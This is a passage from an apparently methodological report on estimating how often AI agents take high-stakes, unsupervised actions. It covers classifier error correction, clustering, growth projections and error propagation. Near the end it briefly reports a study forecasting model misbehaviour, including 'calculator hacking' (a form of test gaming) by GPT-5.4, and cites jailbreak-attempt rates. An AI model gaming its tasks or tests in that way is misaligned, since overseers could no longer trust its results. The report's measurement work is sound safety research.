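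A cohort's average can also change because members leave. Suppose half the users in a cohort grant high autonomy in 10% of sessions and the other half in 30%. If the more cautious half leaves, the average rises from 20% to 30% even though no user has changed. Comparing the remaining users with their own earlier behaviour avoids mistaking this rise for a change in behaviour.

Holding the kind of task constant can also change a result. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report found that the share of successful conversations was about 5 percentage points higher among people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier than among newer users. Comparing only conversations about the same narrow task reduced the gap to about 3 points. Adding controls for model, country and type of use raised it to 4.

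The constant-mix figure helps explain a change, but it is the wrong number for estimating current harm, because 22.5% of July sessions in the example were highly autonomous, not 39%.

Broad averages can also hide growth in one risky kind of use. The March report found that the automated share of Claude's API traffic fell sharply between November and February, while the share of traffic for automated trading and market operations at least doubled. This category includes monitoring markets and proposing investments as well as trading, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that agents controlled twice as much money.

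Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on writing and data analysis doubled from about 10% to 20%. Operating software is more likely than fixing code to involve live systems, but writing a report usually doesn't, so the net effect on high-stakes use is unclear.

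### Changes in the product or the classifier

Product changes can alter a count overnight. Claude Code's switch to automated checks by default, for example, will have changed the number of sessions without user approvals. Claude Code also splits coding work into many small API calls, which Anthropic's Economic Index labels as separate tasks. One record can therefore become many when a user moves a project from the chat product to Claude Code.

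Sometimes several changes happen at once. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, for a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched a new agent product, ChatGPT Work. The 8 million weekly users OpenAI announced days later included users of both Codex and ChatGPT Work. The 5 million reported in June covered only Codex, so the difference between the two figures does not measure Codex's growth.

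Research methods also change between measurements. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic sampled data at a higher rate, added a new classifier and grouped Cowork conversations with chat conversations. An apparent change since the March edition may partly reflect the new grouping.

Changes in traffic can also make a classifier less accurate, even if nobody alters it. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.1% and the sensitivity at 90%, but new kinds of work raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3% (invented figures). The apparent rate then rises from 0.19% to 0.39%, and high-stakes use seems to have doubled.

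People therefore need to check a fresh random sample of labels in each period. Rerunning the classifier on old transcripts shows whether the classifier has changed, but not how well it handles new kinds of work. When a provider replaces its classifier, it should run both versions on the same traffic for a few weeks. This overlap is especially important if the provider deletes transcripts after 30 days, because it can't relabel them later.

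### The window and the total

An estimate needs a stated time period because a figure pooled over several months can describe few of them. Across the 21 months of OpenRouter data from January 2025 to September 2026, 62% of all tokens were in responses that ended in a tool call, but the average of the monthly shares was only 29%. The pooled figure is higher because 61% of the tokens came from the last three months. Both figures are well below the latest month's 76.8%.

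Even an estimate from a short window soon becomes out of date. The OpenRouter share rose from 21.5% in December 2025 to 44.8% in February 2026, so a study of December's traffic published in February would have reported less than half the current share.

A share and a total can also move in opposite directions. Between August and September 2025, the number of tokens in tool-call responses on OpenRouter rose by 40%, from 1.30 to 1.82 trillion, but the tool-call share fell from 8.7% to 8.5% because total use grew slightly faster.

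For agent tools, growth in total use matters far more than the change in action tools' share of it. Stein found that MCP server downloads rose from 0.08 million in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If action tools had stayed at 27% of downloads, their downloads would still have grown 175-fold. The rise in their share to 65% multiplied that growth by only 2.4.

The same arithmetic applies to high-stakes contexts. In the invented month of one billion turns, 0.4% were high-stakes, or 4 million. If use grew fivefold over the next year while the share halved, there would be

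5,000,000,000 × 0.2% = 10 million high-stakes turns

If use of a company's AI grew fivefold while the high-stakes share fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, the company could truthfully report that high-stakes use had become half as common, although there was two and a half times as much of it. If the rate of harm within high-stakes use stayed the same, the expected number of harmful events would rise from 40 to 100 a month. The amount of high-stakes use would decline only if its share fell below 0.08%, a fifth of its original level.

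### Projecting with a range of growth rates

Recent growth rates differ widely between products and between months. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites estimates by the data firm TickerTrends that Codex grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August 2026 and Claude Code by 5.2%. Sustained for a year, these rates would multiply use by about 12 and 2 respectively, but neither is a safe forecast. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose more than fivefold between February and June before its growth slowed sharply. Codex and OpenAI's other work agents went from 10 million weekly users in July to about 20 million by 21 August, much faster than TickerTrends' estimate for Codex would suggest.

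The table projects the 4 million high-stakes turns one year ahead, using those two growth rates and the fivefold case. The projections are based on turns growing as quickly as users, so they are probably too low if each user also delegates more.

| Growth in use | Share halves | Share stays at 0.4% | Share doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 times | 3.9 million | 7.7 million | 15 million |
| 5 times | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million |
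| About 12 times | 23 million | 47 million | 93 million |

The highest projection is 24 times the lowest. This range is separate from any sampling or labelling error in the original 0.4%. A larger sample from the first month would not narrow it, but measuring again after three months would, because by then the projections for 12-fold and 2-fold annual growth differ by more than 50%.

Large shares need a different kind of projection because they can't exceed 100%. OpenRouter's tool-call share grew by a factor of 1.2 between June and September 2026, from 63.8% to 76.8%. Repeating that growth twice would give 111%. Projecting the odds, meaning the share divided by one minus the share, avoids this. The odds rose from 1.76 to 3.31, and the same proportional rise over the next three months would give a share of about 86%. For a category below 1%, the odds and the share are nearly equal, so projecting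 either one gives almost the same result.

### Do frontier users show what ordinary use will become?

One way to forecast use is to look at the people who adopted agents first. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI's staff show what use may look like when there are few barriers to adoption, though they are not representative of typical organisations today. Wilmers and colleagues similarly suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator. By August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees.

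Some evidence supports this. Johnston and colleagues found that in June 2026, organisations outside OpenAI used Codex much as OpenAI's own staff had in the second half of 2025, with engineers well ahead of everyone else. Stein gives a smaller example. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude.ai and eight months before OpenAI built one into ChatGPT.

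OpenAI's staff had unlimited use and a company-wide push to adopt Codex. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. At a law firm that pays for every token and is accountable to its clients, the share may rise much more slowly or stop at a lower level.

Anthropic also doubts that other fields will repeat the pattern in software, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, so people could be slower to trust agents there. Mistakes in these fields can also do serious harm, so high-stakes use might grow more slowly than agent use in general.

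Human attention may be another limit. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Other organisations could respond by delegating less, or they could read less of the output, which would give the agents more autonomy.

Experience doesn't always lead people to delegate more. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but long-standing Claude.ai users are less likely than newcomers to hand over a task with a single instruction. Early adopters also differ from later users. On Claude.ai, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because new sign-ups brought more casual users. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, warn that OpenRouter's data probably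 over-represent sophisticated users and developers, so its 76.8% figure may not represent other users well.

OpenAI could test the idea with data it already has. Its own legal staff barely used Codex in January 2026, but by about early May Codex produced roughly three quarters of their output tokens. For the average legal user at outside organisations, the share was 1.9% in June. If that share had grown at the same pace, it would have reached about 75% by October.

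## One estimate with all its errors

A published frequency usually contains several errors, and a single range has to account for all of them. The following example uses invented figures to show how to get from a raw count to that range.

### From raw count to final range

A provider picks 5,000 of its customers at random and has a classifier label one million of their tool calls from one month. The classifier flags 0.50% of the calls as irreversible, unsupervised and live, meaning nobody can undo the action, nobody approved it and it affects a real system. If the labels were perfect and the calls independent, the margin of error would be only ±0.014 percentage points.

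The classifier has a sensitivity of 80%. In an audit of 2,000 ordinary calls, it wrongly flagged four, a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction for both kinds of error gives

(0.50% − 0.20%) / (80% − 0.20%) = 0.38%

Four errors are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. It could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.51%. The corrected rate would be 0.56% at the low end of that range and zero at the high end, where false positives could account for every flag.

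Checking flagged calls solves most of this problem. Reviewers read 300 randomly chosen flagged calls and confirm 180, or 60%. Since 0.50% of all calls are flagged, about 0.30% of all calls are real cases that the classifier caught, with a 95% interval of 0.27% to 0.33%. Dividing by the sensitivity gives 0.38% again, but the range is now 0.34% to 0.41%. The second audit is much more informative than the first because it includes 120 false alarms instead of four.

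The sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose the provider planted 100 known cases in the data and the classifier caught 80. The true sensitivity could then be between 71% and 87%, which widens the range to 0.33% to 0.43%.

Clustering matters much more. With the design effect of 261 calculated earlier for 5,000 very unequal customers, the margin around the flagged share grows to ±0.22 points, and the range for the true rate becomes 0.20% to 0.56%.

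Finally, the provider handles only 30% of all tool calls. If the rate elsewhere is between zero and five times the provider's own rate, then

lowest overall rate = 0.20% × 30% = 0.06%

highest overall rate = 0.56% × (30% + 70% × 5) = 2.1%

| Step | Estimate | Range | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged share | 0.50% | 0.49% to 0.51% | 0.03 |
| Correct for classifier error, using 2,000 ordinary calls | 0.38% | 0% to 0.56% | 0.56 |
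| Check 300 flagged calls | 0.38% | 0.34% to 0.41% | 0.07 |
| Allow for uncertain sensitivity | 0.38% | 0.33% to 0.43% | 0.10 |
| Allow for clustering | 0.38% | 0.20% to 0.56% | 0.36 |
| Include the unobserved 70% of use | None without a further assumption | 0.06% to 2.1% | 2.0 |

The last range assumes that the multiplier is at most five, so it is not a 95% interval. If the true multiplier were eight, the overall rate could be well above 2.1%.

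The analyst should correct the errors in the reverse of the order in which they arose. Customers first chose a provider, then the provider sampled their calls, and then the classifier labelled them, so the labelling errors should be corrected first and the coverage gap last. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables*, which concerns mercury exposure and children's test results, follows the same rule. In the example, correcting the raw 0.50% for classifier error and then applying the multiplier of five gives 1.43%. Applying the multiplier first gives 1.90%, and correcting that for classifier error gives 2.13%, which is too high because the provider's false alarms were multiplied along with its real cases.

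### Combining the errors by simulation

The ranges for the provider's own rate combine several uncertain quantities. An analyst can calculate such a range by simulation, also known as the Monte Carlo method:

1. Resample the customers, as in the cluster bootstrap, and recalculate the flagged share.
2. Draw a value for the share of flagged calls that are real, from those consistent with 180 out of 300.
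3. Draw a value for the sensitivity, from those consistent with 80 out of 100.
4. Multiply the first value by the second and divide by the third.

After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the range.

A tempting shortcut is to combine the worst end of every range. For the top of the provider's rate, that gives 0.72% × 65.4% / 70.8% = 0.67%, compared with about 0.56% from the simulation. If the three errors are independent, the chance that all of them are at least that extreme in the same direction is 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000. More often, one error partly offsets another. For independent errors, relative margins a, b and c combine approximately as

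combined margin = √(a² + b² + c²)

Here the margins are about 45%, 9% and 10%, which combine to 47%. Adding them would give 64%. The gap grows with the number of uncertain quantities.

Environmental regulators have argued for decades about combining cautious assumptions in one estimate. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* criticised how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed toxic waste sites. The agency wanted no more than 5–10% of exposed people to face a risk above its goal, but its guidance combined so many cautious assumptions that it required far more protection than that. Combining them doesn't always exceed the target by so much. In an example from the EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, the agency's cautious estimate of cancer risk fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles of 5,000 simulated scenarios,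 about where the agency intended.

Simulation can err in the opposite direction. In *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments*, Ferson and Long (1995) warn that it can be overly optimistic when the analyst doesn't know how the inputs are correlated. Suppose two quantities are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Their product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 if the errors are independent, but by a factor of four if the errors are perfectly correlated. Ferson and Long recommend calculating bounds that hold under any correlation, which gives a wider but safer range.

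Averaging over time has the same weakness. Dobi and colleagues smooth Pinterest's daily estimates over a week, which divides the margin of error by √7 if the daily errors are independent. But the same labelling mistake can recur every day, which makes the errors correlated. By their formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of any two days would make the weekly margin twice as wide as it would be if they were independent.

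In the tool-call example, some dependence is easy to include. A large customer whose unusual wording triggers false alarms raises the flagged share but lowers the share of flags that reviewers confirm. The simulation will include this relationship if the analyst keeps each customer's audited calls with that customer in the first step and recalculates both shares from the same draw. It can't include a shared cause that appears nowhere in the data. For example, the classifier may miss unfamiliar payment systems, which would make the provider's estimated rate too low. If a rival handles more of those systems, a multiplier based on the same classifier would also be too low.

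The multiplier is also better left out of the simulation. Drawing it at random between zero and five would narrow the final range to roughly 0.14% to 1.7% without adding any information about the other providers. In its guidance, the EPA similarly criticized the Monte Carlo software of the day for treating ignorance of a quantity as variation in it.

### A real example with AI reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) combined clustering and classifier error in this way. The study compared the criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of the same 82 scientific papers. A language model compared 23,642 pairs of criticisms, one from a human and one from an AI, and classified 7.5% as making the same point.

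In 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model recognised 61 of 70 true matches and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94 pairs. Correcting for these errors lowers the rate from 7.5% to 5.1%. To find the interval, Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 82 papers with replacement, recalculated the apparent rate, drew new values for the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction.

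The resulting 95% interval was 0.3% to 9.0%. It would have been about 4.7% to 5.5% if the pairs had been independent and the error rates known exactly. Nearly all of the extra width comes from the false-positive rate, since three errors in 94 leave an uncertainty of about ±4 percentage points in the corrected rate. Judging another million pairs would therefore hardly have narrowed the interval.

The interval may still be too narrow because the simulation treats the 164 labelled pairs as independent, although they came from only 32 papers. Resampling the pairs by paper would be safer. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, does part of this by resampling its annotated examples along with its test tasks.

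An error common to two estimates can also cancel out when they are compared. Pairs of criticisms from two different humans matched 3.4% of the time after correction (interval 0% to 7.7%). That interval overlaps heavily with the one for human–AI pairs. But if the model has the same false-positive rate for both kinds of pair, that rate cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the difference is less uncertain than the two intervals suggest. Kim and colleagues had no labelled human–human pairs to test this assumption. A provider that uses the same classifier to compare two months makes a similar assumption.

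### What more data can and can't shrink

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used a language model to classify 17.7 million German tweets and found that about a third portrayed opponents as enemies or insulted them. If the labels were perfect and the tweets independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.02 percentage points. But Pournaki and Olbrich corrected the model's errors using 1,000 tweets that they had labelled by hand, which implies a margin of perhaps two or three points. They had initially disagreed on how to label 256 of those tweets. Classifying more tweets with the model wouldn't reduce that margin or resolve the disagreement.

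In the tool-call example, what helps depends on which data the provider collects:

- Ten times as many calls from the same customers would change almost nothing.
- Ten times as many audited calls and planted cases would narrow the range for the provider's rate only from 0.20%–0.56% to about 0.21%–0.54%, because clustering dominates.
- Four times as many customers would narrow it to about 0.28%–0.48%.

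Even if the provider knew its own rate exactly, the overall rate could still be anywhere from 0.11% to 1.43%, a range nearly two thirds as wide as the original final range. Lowering the multiplier from five to two would reduce the top of the final range from 2.1% to about 0.95% without any more calls from the provider, but justifying the lower multiplier would require evidence from other companies.

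Reducing other errors also requires a new source of evidence. If the planted cases are easier to recognise than real ones, planting thousands more would make the sensitivity estimate more precise, but it would still be too high. Dobi and colleagues likewise found that when the quality of labelling decisions is the limiting factor, a larger sample doesn't help, and the team has to improve its instructions and have people check selected cases.

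### From a frequency to a risk estimate

If 0.06% to 2.1% of one billion monthly tool calls are irreversible, unsupervised and live, and one in 100,000 of those is harmful, there would be between 6 and 210 harmful events a month.

Multiplying an average frequency by an average rate of harmful action can also cause an error, because the two may vary together. The table splits the invented month of one billion turns into two kinds of work.

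| Kind of work | Turns | High-stakes share | Harmful events per million high-stakes turns | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 500 million | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finance | 500 million | 0.7% | 19 | 66.5 |
| Simple average or total | 1 billion | 0.4% | 10 | 67 |

Multiplying the averages gives 4 million high-stakes turns × 10 per million = 40 events, but the true expected number is 67. The missing 27 events come from the covariance:

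average of (share × harm rate) = average share × average harm rate + covariance of share and harm rate

Each kind of work differs from the average by 0.3 percentage points in its share and 9 per million in its harm rate. The covariance is 0.003 × 0.000009, or 27 events per billion turns. It is positive because finance work is above average on both measures. If the harm rates were swapped, the averages would stay the same, but the covariance would be −27 and the expected number would be 13. This could happen, perhaps, if companies tested their financial agents more carefully.

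Multiplying the number of high-stakes turns by an overall harm rate gives the correct total if the rate is an average over those turns, with each turn counting equally. Here that rate is 16.75 per million, and 4 million × 16.75 per million = 67. Tests of AI behaviour rarely provide such an average, because their designers choose how many tests of each kind to include.

Multiplying within each kind of context and then adding the results is safer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this for misuse, multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success for each type of attack before summing. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, notes that such sums don't require independence, as long as no loss is counted twice. Dependence does affect how the harm is distributed. An average of 67 events a month could mean about 67 every month, or 804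 in one month after a faulty update and none for the rest of the year.

Analysts often have to take each factor in an estimate from a different source. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates a platform's annual liability for copyright violations at around $10,000. It multiplies the number of queries by the share of real chatbot queries that try to get around a model's safeguards (about 1%), a model's failure rate on a set of adversarial test prompts (0.6%), the chance of a lawsuit and the typical damages. The paper fairly presents this as an order-of-magnitude illustration. The 1% includes attempts that have nothing to do with copyright, and the test prompts may be harder or easier to refuse than the ones people actually send.

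Measuring behaviour in a random sample of real contexts avoids the covariance problem, because each kind of context appears as often as it does in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the misbehaviour rates observed after release.

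The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured at 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, not because people's requests had changed. These two sources of error sometimes partly cancelled out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were small.

### What a published frequency should state

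A reader can redo most of these calculations if the publisher gives seven pieces of information. The table shows what the provider in the tool-call example might report, with some further invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Share of tool calls |
| Threshold | Nobody can undo the action, nobody approved it, and it affects a real system; full classifier instructions attached |
| Window | 1 to 30 June |
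| Coverage | One provider, with about 30% of all tool calls |
| Label audit | 180 of 300 flagged calls confirmed; 4 of 2,000 ordinary calls wrongly flagged; 80 of 100 planted cases caught |
| Clustering | 5,000 randomly chosen customers; design effect of 261; largest customer made 4% of calls |
| Exclusions | Customers with zero-retention agreements, employees' own use and known safety tests |

Raw audit counts are more useful than percentages. A false-positive rate of 0.2% could mean four errors in 2,000 calls or 400 in 200,000. With only four errors, the false-positive rate is so uncertain that the corrected rate could be zero.

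Existing studies already report much of this. For its tool-call figures, Anthropic states the unit, the approximate period, the provider and the main exclusions, but not how the calls were divided among customers, so readers can't calculate the design effect. Williams and colleagues state clearly that they excluded business accounts, API traffic, Codex, employees' conversations and any conversation with an attached file. Their data would almost certainly not include an agent running an overnight payment job, however accurate the forecasts are for ordinary chats.

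Publishers should also keep the records behind each figure. For every daily run, Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items and their weights, the model's labels, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy that produced them. If someone later questions a rise in the estimate, the team can check whether people's behaviour changed or only the instructions did.
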